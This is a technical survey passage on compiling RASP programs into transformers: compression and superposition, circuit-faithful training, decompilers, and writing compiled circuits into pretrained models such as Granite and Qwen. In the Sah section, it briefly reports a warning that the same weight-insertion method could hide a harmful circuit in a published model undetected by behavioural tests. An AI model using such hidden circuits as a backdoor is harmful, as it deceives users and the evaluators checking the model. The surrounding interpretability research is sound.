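This can't be the whole explanation if the sequence has three or more tokens, because a head whose key is a single number can favour only the smallest or the largest position. To pick a position in the middle, the head needs a second signal. One candidate is the helper dimension that selector width leaves in the stream, which contains 1/(1 + w) for a count of w. If its direction overlaps with those of `target_pos`, the head could combine the two numbers, for instance as

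```
score = −w − 3/(1 + w)
```

For counts of 0, 1 and 2, this gives −3, −2.5 and −3, so the middle position has the highest score. The token dimensions could also supply such a signal, and layer outputs alone don't show which of these the model used.

### Whether the program is still known

Researchers compile models to have a known answer to check tools against, but part of that answer is wrong for the compressed `sort_unique` model. If a tool correctly reported that the model stores the target position as a number, a researcher relying on the compiler's labels would count this as a mistake because they would expect a one-hot vector.

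The layers' own weights are frozen during compression, so each layer still applies the same function to its input. A layer with all-zero weights, for example, still does nothing. But the input is now a mixture of overlapping features, so a dimension's label, such as `target_pos:1`, is no longer guaranteed to describe what the dimension contains.

Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the annotations are no longer an exact ground truth. They also see an opportunity, because such discrepancies could show how neural networks tend to represent a computation without reverse-engineering a whole model.

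In the code's README, Lindner and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that the learned embedding keeps the model's computation "faithful" to the original program. That is the purpose of the layer loss, and it may be true of `frac_prevs`, the README's only example. But the `sort_unique` experiment shows that the method doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so anyone who compresses another program has to compare the layer outputs again.

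Repeating the experiments takes some work because DeepMind released only part of the code. The repository contains a transformer with a compressed residual stream and a randomly initialized W, but not the code that trains W, so users have to write the losses and the training loop themselves. They also need to set the transformer to expand the stream before every layer, as in the paper. If it expands the stream only before the final output, the layers work directly in d dimensions and Tracr's weight matrices don't fit.

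### Compression with an added ReLU

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on programs that reverse and sort sequences. They added a ReLU after the expansion, which removes negative interference. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the ReLU would turn [1, −1/2, −1/2] back into [1, 0, 0].

They wanted to measure superposition without knowing a model's features in advance. For this they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If p_i is entry i's share of the total activation, the number of *effective features* is

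```
F = exp(−sum over i of p_i · log p_i)
```

Twelve entries that are all used equally give F = 12, and entries that are rarely active add little to F. A stream with N dimensions is in superposition if F is greater than N.

The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model had about 10. Transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features. As compression reduced the reversal model's width, the ratio of effective features to dimensions (F/N) rose from about 0.3 and levelled off at 1. With further compression, the number of effective features fell along with the width, and performance declined until it collapsed.

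Bereska and colleagues hoped to use these models to test their measure at different levels of superposition, but the models never exceeded a ratio of 1. They think the likely reason is a lack of sparsity, because reversing or sorting a sequence uses much the same features on every input. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings.

This is consistent with the overlapping indices in `frac_prevs`, because F/N is one figure for the whole stream, and a few features can overlap while the overall ratio stays at or below 1. It also suggests that compression mostly removes dimensions the compiled model never needed, and that Tracr programs may be less useful for studying superposition than Lindner and colleagues had hoped. The measurements don't show whether the compressed models still follow their programs step by step.

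### Training a new model to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) object that linear compression doesn't change a compiled model's structure, so all-zero components remain. They instead trained a new transformer to reproduce the compiled model's *circuit*, the heads and MLPs that perform its computation and the connections between them. The new models have up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr's usually have one or two, so some heads aren't part of the circuit. Each component in the compiled model's circuit corresponds to a component in the same layer of the new model.

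The training relies on *interchange interventions*, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace one component's output with its output on another input. For example, the compiled `frac_prevs` model receives "xacx", but its first MLP's output comes from a run on "aaax". The later attention head then reads an "x" only at the last position, and the model returns [0, 0, 0, 1/4] instead of [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. If the new model uses its own first MLP for the same purpose, this replacement should change its output in the same way.

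The method, called Strict Interchange Intervention Training, combines three losses:

| Loss | Replacement | Required output of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | none | the correct answer |
| interchange | matching components in both models | the compiled model's output after the replacement |
| strictness | a component outside the circuit, in the new model only | the correct answer for the original input |

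The first two losses come from an earlier method. Gupta and colleagues found that they aren't enough, because models trained without the strictness loss often used components outside the circuit to calculate their answers.

InterpBench contains 85 models based on Tracr circuits and one based on a circuit from a language model. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 of the Tracr-based models in detail, having trained each until it passed every interchange and strictness test on the validation data. The models' weights also look more ordinary than Tracr's compiled weights. In the `frac_prevs` model, for instance, the first MLP's output weights are distributed very similarly to those of a conventionally trained transformer.

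These tests show which component does a job but not how it stores the result. Training compares outputs after swapping whole heads or MLPs, so a model could pass even if it stored `target_pos` as a number. The change that undermined the compressed `sort_unique` model would therefore not count as an error in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues suggest training at the level of subspaces, which would be a step towards specifying the encodings too. They also say their models have too few features to show superposition, because each performs only one task.

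The circuits may not be exact either. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros did. This could happen if a component adds the same vector to the stream for every input. Replacing its output with the average, or with its output from another input, would leave that vector in place, but replacing it with zeros would remove it. Gupta and colleagues say the result "may indicate" that the circuits are not entirely true, though they add that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

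In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso point out another possible loophole in the strictness loss, which replaces only one component at a time. Two heads outside the circuit could perform the same calculation, and a later MLP could ignore whichever result differed from the rest, so replacing either head alone would not affect the output. To prevent this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace a random set of unused components together, choosing each with 50% probability.

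They also trained several circuits into one model that all passed through the same MLP. They hoped its neurons would become *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to unrelated things, as often happens in language models. This would bring back some of the untidiness that InterpBench's single-task models lack. However, they designed these circuits by hand instead of compiling them, and they didn't have time to check whether the neurons had become polysemantic.

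The training method doesn't work reliably for every program. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied it to 30 more programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. One program didn't compile within their time limit, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight usable models. Tuning may be part of the reason, since Gupta and colleagues adjusted the weight of the strictness loss for each task, using values between 0.4 and 10.

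Sun and Toneva had more success using the same technique on six programs for detecting permutations. All 600 variants they produced reached an accuracy of at least 96%. The six programs compute the same function, so the similarity scores are some evidence that the variants kept more than their program's output. But Sun and Toneva used the variants to test the similarity score, so the scores aren't an independent check on the variants.

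Even when training succeeds, a circuit of heads and MLPs is a coarse description of a program. Two programs can use the same heads and MLPs, connected in the same way, and differ only in what those components calculate. Tan and colleagues checked InterpBench for duplicates and excluded 48 models because they had the same circuits as eight others.

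## Reading programs back from compiled weights and installing them in trained models

Tracr can compile large numbers of programs automatically, and each compiled model comes with its source code. Researchers have used these pairs of weights and code to train *decompilers*, neural networks that read a transformer's weights and output the program they implement.

### A decompiler trained on compiled models

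Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs. Their generator starts with a pool of two variables, `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly picks a random RASP operation, favouring those common in handwritten programs, fills its inputs with suitable variables from the pool and adds the result to the pool. After a while it also removes each variable it uses, so the pool shrinks until one variable is left, which becomes the output.

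Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile or that its validator rejected. They also discarded programs with more than two SequenceMaps, because some of these took minutes to compile instead of less than a second. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines.

The decompiler is itself a transformer, with a design similar to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. It receives a compiled model as a sequence of 8 to 42 weight matrices. Each matrix becomes a list of numbers, labelled with its shape, layer, head and role. For each line of the program, the decompiler outputs four symbols, which give the operation and up to three inputs. It only has to choose predicates and elementwise functions from a fixed list.

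Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 newly generated programs. In one test, it predicted each symbol from the correct preceding symbols. In the other, it wrote the whole program by itself.

| Share of test programs | Correct preceding symbols supplied | Decompiler writes alone |
|---|---|---|
| identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| runs without compilation errors | 60% | 91% |
| same input-output behaviour as the original | 41% | 73% |

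The second column of results is the relevant one for decompiling an unknown model, since nobody could supply the correct symbols. The decompiler does better there on two of the three measures. This can happen because there are often several ways to write a program, for example with two independent lines in either order. A decompiler that continues from its own output can stick to one version. In the other test, the supplied symbols may conflict with its earlier predictions, and its predictions then combine parts of different versions.

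Compiled weights also don't always determine which program produced them. In one case, the original program took the absolute value of a selector width, while the decompiled version left positive numbers unchanged and replaced all others with 0. A selector width is a count, which is never negative, so both functions produce the same entries in Tracr's lookup table, and no decompiler could tell from the table which one the programmer had used.

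However, the 73% may overstate how well the decompiler would handle unfamiliar programs. When Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their programs, about 60% behaved like at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, and about 5% were exact duplicates. The test programs came from the same generator, so some probably also appear in the training data.

Compiled weights are also unusually easy to read, because they are mostly zeros and follow regular patterns. Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that a fixed procedure could reverse the compiler, but only for Tracr's own models. Baker therefore trained a decompiler too, hoping to extend it to more natural weights. It predicted up to 73% of program symbols correctly, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen's 73% refers to whole programs. Thurnherr and Riesen don't expect their decompiler to work on ordinary trained weights, which are dense and irregular.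 It also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles.

General-purpose language models can now decompile some networks without special training, but the same limit applies. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small network that plays the game Breakout. Both models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had itself written this network's weights to carry out an explicit plan, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games in the ordinary way, Astra could tell where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

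Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from small trained transformers instead. They rewrite each one as a very long program in a RASP variant with softmax attention, then remove the parts that hardly affect its predictions. Where the models generalised to longer inputs, this produced short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for models that didn't generalise.

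### What Tracr assumes about the transformer

A compiled program can't simply be copied into an existing language model, because Tracr designs its weights for a particular kind of transformer. The most serious difference is normalisation. Many current language models apply *RMSNorm* before each layer, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

```
RMSNorm(x) = x / sqrt((x_1² + ... + x_D²) / D)
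```

They then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Suppose someone adds RMSNorm, with all these factors equal to 1, before the attention head of the 14-dimensional `frac_prevs` model. On "xacx", the vectors for "a" and "c" contain three 1s at this point. Those for "x" contain four, because `is_x` is also 1, and the BOS vector contains two. RMSNorm therefore multiplies them by 2.16, 1.87 and 2.65 respectively. The last "x" should attend equally to all four tokens, but its scores change as follows:

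```
                   BOS     x     a     c     x
without RMSNorm     50   100   100   100   100
with RMSNorm       247   350   404   404   350
```

The head now attends almost entirely to "a" and "c" and returns 0 instead of 1/2. Huang and colleagues faced the same obstacle in the other direction. Their translation works only if a fixed linear map can replace each layer norm with little effect on the model's behaviour.

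Tracr's other assumptions cause problems too:

| Tracr's transformer | Many current language models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLPs | SwiGLU MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input | the difference of two ReLUs no longer gives a step |
| one-hot positions in the residual stream | rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | selectors and MLPs have no `indices` to read |
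| a BOS token with known contents | no BOS token, or one whose vector also contains other features | heads have no reliable default for empty selector rows |
| separate dimensions for each variable | a residual stream that already uses all its dimensions | the program's variables mix with the model's features |

Some models don't use attention in every layer. In Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, 24 of the 32 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative.

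### Distilling a compiled algorithm into GPT-2

One way around these differences is to train a language model to imitate the compiled model. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) did this with GPT-2-large and three RASP programs compiled for causal attention. The programs check Shuffle-Dyck brackets, count the "x"s in a text and add two numbers.

They added a linear map that translates GPT-2's residual stream into the smaller stream of the compiled model, and trained GPT-2 and the map together on the sum of three losses:

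```
L_CE   = cross-entropy loss on the answers to the task
L_ALG  = average over layers i of 1 − cos(mapped stream of GPT-2, compiled stream)
L_KL   = divergence from the original GPT-2's predictions on web text
```

The second loss makes GPT-2 represent the program's variables, and the third preserves its other abilities. But GPT-2 could still represent the variables without using them. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore intervened after the last layer that L_ALG covers. They kept the part of the stream that the linear map reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another training example, so later layers could get the answer only from the part that encodes the program's variables.

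For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 without L_ALG or the replacement. The accuracies on new examples of the same kind were as follows.

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| brackets | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| addition | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| counting | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The side effects were mostly small. Perplexity on Shakespeare's text, which measures how poorly a model predicts it, rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Sentiment classification varied more, improving from 67.4% to 75.2% after the bracket program but falling to 65.0% after addition and 64.0% after counting. Each experiment used a single random seed, so these differences may be due to chance.

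Vergara-Browne and Soto also tested whether the model used the program's variables. In the bracket model, noise in the directions that encode them reduced performance more than noise in the same number of random directions. This is evidence that the variables affect the answer, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 calculates them as the program does. Inputs unlike the training data are a better test of that:

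| Test | Can the compiled model do it? | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| brackets: last bracket missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| brackets: three times longer | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| brackets: a new bracket type | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| addition: carrying through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| addition: four-digit numbers | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| counting: only "x"s | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
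| counting: "z" in place of "y" | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| counting: three times longer | no | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The method clearly helped with brackets, but the compiled model itself can't do two of those three tests, so GPT-2 can't simply have been running a copy of it. In the counting task, replacing "y" with "z" makes no difference to the RASP program, yet the trained model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model doesn't seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. They hope that models with injected algorithms could serve as a ground truth for interpretability tools, but these results suggest they would do so only near the training data, if at all.

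### Writing circuits into pretrained weights

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) calculates the new weights without any training, as Tracr does. Sah's compiler generates circuits for arithmetic and Boolean logic and inserts them into existing language models, mainly IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. It doesn't accept RASP programs.

Sah gives the circuit its own dimensions by widening Granite's residual stream from 2,560 to 3,700 dimensions and setting all weights between the old and new ones to zero. RMSNorm still connects the two parts, because it averages over the old and new entries together. If the new entries are small, this makes the old ones too large by a factor of √(3700/2560). Sah compensates by multiplying their normalisation weights by the inverse, about 0.83. Without this correction, Granite's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 76.7%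 to 57.5%.

RMSNorm also multiplies the circuit's own variables by an unknown factor λ, which can vary more than 250-fold. Sah stores a constant 1 next to each variable x, much like Tracr's dimension `one`. After normalisation, the layer receives r = λ and v = λx, so it can recover x as v/r. A SwiGLU layer can approximate this division with a sum over hidden units:

```
v/r ≈ (12Δ/π²) · sum over k of SiLU(−e^(kΔ)·r) · (−e^(kΔ)·v),   Δ = 0.55
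```

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s)). The factors e^(kΔ) form a grid in which each is about 1.7 times the one before. A change in λ shifts the active units along this grid but leaves their sum almost unchanged. The constant comes from replacing the sum with an integral and substituting t for e^(kΔ)·r. This gives v/r times the integral of t/(eᵗ + 1) from 0 to infinity, and that integral equals π²/12. With a wide enough grid, the relative error from using a sum is below 0.001%.

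A step between 0 and 1 takes two layers. The first computes a number p that is nearly zero when x is below the threshold and clearly positive when x is above it. The second uses the grid to divide p by itself, which gives about 1 if p is large enough for the grid and about 0 otherwise. Sah proves that a single SwiGLU layer without biases can't produce such a step for every λ, because its output shrinks to zero with λ².

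In Granite, the circuit moves digits between tokens with attention heads. Rotary embeddings make the attention score depend on how far a token is from the one the head is looking for. If this distance is δ, the score is proportional to

```
S(δ) = sum over m of w_m · cos(δ·ω_m)
```

where the frequencies ω_m are fixed and the weights w_m can be chosen. Many of Granite's frequencies are so low that, with positive weights, S stays at 0.61 or above at unwanted distances, compared with 1 at the right one. With some negative weights, Sah keeps S(0) at 1 and lowers S to −0.355 or less for all distances from 1 to 1,024. Tokens outside the calculation get keys and values of zero. Their score of 0 is higher than the negative ones, so a head whose target is missing attends to them and copies nothing. They thus serve the same purpose as Tracr's BOS token.

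Qwen's circuit uses short convolutions instead of attention to shift values by up to three tokens at a time. Sah extends 12 of the Gated DeltaNet layers with parts that perform these convolutions and have no memory. The original parts of these layers keep their memory.

Sah tested both models on 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with numbers of up to six digits. The circuit doesn't multiply numbers when the result would be too large.

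| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| original model: first number in the answer is correct | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| with the circuit: first number in the answer is correct | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| with the circuit: digits from the circuit are correct | 99.2% | 100% |
| school maths problems (GSM8K), before and after | 73.2% → 74.2% | 75.6% → 76.4% |
| GPU memory in GiB, before and after | 6.8 → 13.6 | 7.9 → 19.1 |
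| GPU memory with sparse storage of the circuit | 7.9 | 10.7 |

Granite's circuit also produces only correct digits when it uses 32-bit numbers. The remaining errors arise after the circuit finishes, when the original model takes over and may add something to the answer. If an unwanted decimal part also counts as an error, Granite's score is 90.8%.

In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on 12,800 examples gave accuracies of 42.2% for Granite and 61.7% for Qwen, compared with 96.7% and 99.7% for the circuits. The fine-tuning baseline is weak, though, because it lowered Qwen's accuracy from the original model's 73.7%.

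The circuits had little effect on other text. Neither responded to any of 11,134 inputs outside its domain, and both models passed all of Sah's planned tests for a loss of language ability. But an early version of the circuit wrote numbers one digit at a time, while Granite normally reads them in chunks of one to three digits. Granite often misread the results, and its score on 60 GSM8K problems fell from 68.3% to 36.7%, although the circuit's calculations were correct in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems. Writing numbers in the usual chunks solved this.

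Without a BOS token, Granite solved only 23 of 32 problems that began with a number, whereas Qwen solved them all. Each circuit can also handle numbers only up to a fixed number of digits. Sah warns that someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model in the same way, and that ordinary behavioural tests might not find it.

Low numerical precision is another obstacle to compiling circuits into language models. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't represent every integer above 256. In a Tracr step with a steepness of 100, an input 3.5 above the threshold gives hidden units of 351 and 350. bfloat16 rounds the first to 352, so the step outputs 2 instead of 1. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) uses a step made from the same two ReLUs, but with a steepness of 1 and integer inputs. Chawla and Dhiman trained a small story generator whose sums stay within the exact range and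 compiled it into 40 layers in front of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In their tests, the compiled generator produced the same characters as a separate integer version. The restrictions made the generator worse at predicting new stories. It needed 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for an existing small model without them.

### How ALTA differs from Tracr

*ALTA* compiles a program into a new transformer, as Tracr does, but it reuses the same attention and MLP weights in every layer, so the program can loop. For example, one ALTA program computes whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s (its parity). At first, only the first position is marked as finished. In each layer, an unfinished position whose left neighbour is finished combines its bit with the neighbour's and is then marked as finished. On [1, 0, 1], two layers give [1, 1, 0], and the final 0 means the number of 1s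 is even.

Every layer writes to the same dimensions, so the MLP has to clear each head's output before the next attention layer, whereas Tracr never clears a variable.

ALTA also builds MLPs from rules such as "if the left neighbour is finished and this position isn't, mark it as finished", with one hidden unit per rule, whereas Tracr uses lookup tables over all pairs of values. A full lookup table for checking whether ten letters spell one of 1,000 words would need 26¹⁰ entries, about 140 trillion, but 1,000 rules are enough. ALTA's largest example translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, yet the MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

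ALTA's selectors are simpler than Tracr's, because they can test only whether a key equals the query or belongs to a set stored at the query position. For a condition such as `<=`, the program must first store the set of all permitted keys there. ALTA also supports relative positions, so a program can refer to the left neighbour without an index. This allows the parity program to work on inputs of any length, given enough layers.

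Tracr would silently compile some categorical averages into wrong answers. ALTA treats these averages as undefined, and the interpreter reports an error if the program uses one, but only when the programmer runs an input that triggers the problem.

ALTA keeps some of Tracr's restrictions. Its transformers have no layer normalisation, its support for numerical calculations is limited, and its programs can't output probabilities. Loops can also make the models very deep. The program for translating commands needs up to 512 layers for its longest inputs.
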